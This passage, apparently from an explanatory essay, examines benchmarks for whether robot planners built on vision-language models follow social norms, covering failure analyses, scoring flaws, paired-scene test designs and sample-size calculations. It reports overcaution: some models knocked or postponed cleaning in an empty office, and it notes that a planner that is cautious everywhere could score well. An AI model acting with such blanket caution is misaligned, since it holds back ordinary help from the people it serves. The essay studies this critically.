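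NormPredictor's training pictures covered the same eleven kinds of errand as the test, so it had to select which of eleven familiar norms applied to each new picture. A robot in an unfamiliar house would need to detect norms that its makers had not thought of, which is much harder.

### Seeing an object and noticing that it matters

EgoNormia attributes under a quarter of errors to perception, yet describing the scene helped a lot in NormAct. These results are compatible if perception means identifying what is there. Gemini 3 Pro could probably have answered "Is there a crossing?" correctly and still have planned a route across the traffic, because an errand to a bin gave it no reason to check for one. EgoNormia's lists of possible actions also point to what matters, since an option about stepping into the mud draws a model's attention to the mud.

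Zhao and colleagues' analysis of failures fits this explanation. GPT-4o-mini labelled the failures by cause. When planners had no hint, the most common label was failure to recognise the relevant norm, which applied to 47.3 per cent of all trials. When planners were given the exact rule, this fell to 12.5 per cent. Failures to balance the norm and the goal rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent, since planners that had recognised the norm could now get the balance wrong. These labels are rough. A person who checked 120 of them, and could see the label while deciding, agreed with 97.

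Sometimes models fail because they can't see an object clearly. In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) hid sensitive items such as medical records among up to 20 ordinary objects in simulated rooms. From a distance, models missed more of the sensitive items as the clutter grew. When they could ask for closer views, most found about 80 per cent of them, however cluttered the room was. A robot unsure about a piece of paper could therefore often solve the problem by moving closer, though the paper's owner might object.

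In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, models watched somebody hide an item and heard that it should stay private. Then a person who didn't know this asked for everything on the desk to go to a public filing cabinet. The models had to remember why the item mattered and choose, from three possible actions, the two that helped without touching it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose exactly those two in 51 per cent of cases, but most models did so in under 30 per cent. Random choices would succeed in 14 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash was among the best at spotting sensitive items, yet it selected all three actions more than half the time.

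### Weak points in the NormAct results

An episode can end as soon as the planner decides its errand is done. Someone who eats the bread and means to wash the bowl later would fail this test, because the washing is due only after the goal is met. The two errands with 0.0 per cent compliance, the bowl and the mop, both involve a duty that comes after the goal. But the way episodes end can't explain most of the overall gap, because average compliance would still be only about 30 per cent without those two errands. Planners that knew they should return the mop also did so half the time, so it was possible to return it before the episode ended.

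Some of the scoring rules are stricter than the norms they represent. The hint is not to enter the bedroom without permission, but an agent that gets permission and enters still fails. At the friend's house, the agent is not allowed to pick up a drink even after the friend has offered it. Others are very lenient. An agent that speaks to the person near the teddy bear earns both marks at once, whether or not it takes the bear. This helps to explain the 97 per cent in the table.

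People might also disagree with the norms. Some hosts would rather a guest left the washing-up alone, and a friend who asks for help finding a ball may well want the bedroom searched too. In several errands the agent plays a person who is hungry, thirsty or tired, so the results don't establish what people would want from a robot in the same house.

Zhao and colleagues ran each planner once per scene and hint. Vision-language models can give different answers to the same request, so some individual results would change in a second run. Averages over 550 scenes are more stable, but the scenes come from only eleven templates. A planner that misinterprets one template may fail all 50 scenes built from it, and those failures amount to little more than one mistake. The scenes are also synthetic and lack the glare, motion blur and half-hidden objects found in images from a robot's camera.

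These problems could change the figures considerably. They hardly threaten the finding that these three planners followed norms far more often when reminded, because compliance more than doubled when the planners were given the exact rule instead of no hint. But every scene in NormAct calls for the norm, so a planner that always asks permission, always waits and always tidies up would do very well. Following the norm in this test therefore doesn't show whether a planner has responded to the scene or is just cautious everywhere.

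### Pairs of scenes that differ in one cue

To test whether graffiti makes people litter, researchers compared the same alley with and without graffiti. A test of planners could use the same method. Suppose a robot in a café has to bring a chair to a table. In one scene a scarf hangs over the back of the nearest chair, and in the other the same scarf hangs on a coat stand. Both scenes contain the same objects, but only the first suggests that somebody has reserved the chair. In that scene, the robot should ask before taking the chair or choose another.

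The results for three imaginary planners show why one scene isn't enough. Each figure is the share of trials in which the robot asks about the nearest chair or leaves it alone.

| Scene | Should the robot hold back? | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf on the chair | Yes | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Scarf on the coat stand | No | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Scarf on the chair, different floor tiles | Yes | 100% | 0% | 88% |
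| Scarf on the chair after closing, when the owner wants all chairs stacked | No | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Planner A does best in the first scene, but the second scene shows that it does not respond to the scarf. The effect of the cue is the difference between the first two rows, which is 0 points for planners A and B and 85 points for planner C.

The third scene is a control. New floor tiles shouldn't affect whether the robot takes the chair, and for planner C they make a difference of only 2 points. If they had made a difference of 40 points, its response to the scarf might just reflect a general tendency to react to changes in the image. This risk is real, since nearly all the models Fang and colleagues tested judged actions less accurately when the pictures were blurred or given a fisheye distortion.

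In the fourth scene, a scarf is still on a chair, but the norm no longer applies because the customers have gone home. A planner that has only learned to associate scarves with reserved chairs would wrongly treat the chair as reserved.

Researchers could add scenes in which cues conflict. For example, a scarf might hang on a chair while a card on the table warns that staff will remove unattended belongings. Such scenes may have no single right answer, so researchers should also show them to people and compare how often people and planners choose each action.

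Such a test should also avoid the problems that critics found in the Groningen experiments. The researchers would need to set the scoring rules and the number of scenes beforehand, and whoever scores doubtful cases shouldn't know which version the robot saw. Planners are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can erase a planner's memory and show it both versions of a scene.

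### The nearest existing test

Wang and colleagues have built a test close to this. In their simulated rooms, the task and the possible actions stay the same while the social situation changes. A robot told to clean an office may find a meeting in progress, one person working or nobody there. The model receives images and matching sounds and must pick the most appropriate action. The correct answer is the action people rated highest in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, which presented the same scenarios as text.

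No model chose correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 got 64 per cent right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45 per cent. When the task was to bring a resident some water, nine out of ten models chose to talk to him whether he was waiting for the water or on the phone. Several models made the opposite mistake in the empty office, where they knocked first or put off the cleaning. A test that included only the meeting would not have detected this excessive caution and might have scored it as correct.

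The changes in these scenes mostly involve people, such as five colleagues round a table and the sound of their voices, so they don't show whether a model responds to the physical setting. To test that, researchers would have to keep the people the same, or leave them out, and change only an object such as the scarf. The models also chose from a short list, which makes the relevant considerations easier to spot than in NormAct. Nobody seems to have combined NormAct's open planning with pairs of scenes that differ in a single physical cue.

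### How many scenes a test needs

The number of scenes depends mainly on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. If a share *p*₁ of robots hold back without the cue and *p*₂ with it, the number of independent scenes needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (the test's power).

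For a difference as large as the one in the Groningen alley, 33 versus 69 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.435 / 0.130, or about 27 scenes per condition. For 33 versus 38 per cent, it gives 7.85 × 0.457 / 0.0025, or about 1,430. The second difference is about a seventh as large, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the test needs over fifty times as many scenes.

By the same formula, detecting the rise in the NormBank result, from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent, would take about 3,300 scenes per condition if each condition used a separate set of scenes. NormAct has 550, so the retrieved norms may have helped slightly or not at all.

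Using pairs can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose that in 6 per cent of pairs the planner holds back only when the cue is present, and in 1 per cent only when it is absent. Adding the cue then raises the overall rate of holding back by five points, for example from 33 to 38 per cent. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the planner's behaviour changed, would need about 220 pairs in total to detect this difference.

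All these figures assume independent scenes, but fifty views of the same café are not independent. If each template has *m* scenes whose results have a correlation of ρ, then *N* scenes are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 50 scenes per template and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, NormAct's 550 scenes would be equivalent to about 51. Researchers would do better to build many different cafés, hallways and shops than to add more views of each.

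### Tests on physical robots

All the action tests here use simulated bodies, and the others use pictures or videos. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) comes closer to a robot's real surroundings. In its human study, 54 people looked at images from SCAND, a collection of recordings of robots moving among people, and chose one of three or four paths drawn on each. The researchers gave a vision-language model the same choice twelve times per image. In most scenes, the path people preferred was among the model's two most frequent choices. However, people often disagreed about the best path, and choosing a path on a picture is easier than following it through a moving crowd.

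A physical robot would face difficulties that these tests leave out. It might see the scarf only after gripping the chair, or the customer might return while the robot is still planning. Kim and colleagues note that their simulator omits motor control and the timing of real interaction, and that success in it doesn't establish how a robot would behave in a real home.

Staging real scenes is slow because somebody has to move the scarf and reset the robot between trials. A team could realistically stage 27 cafés with the scarf on the chair and 27 with it on the stand, enough to detect a very large effect, but hardly the 2,860 cafés needed to detect a small one. Researchers could use simulation to find which cues a planner responds to, then stage only the strongest to see whether it still responds to them with a real camera in a real room.
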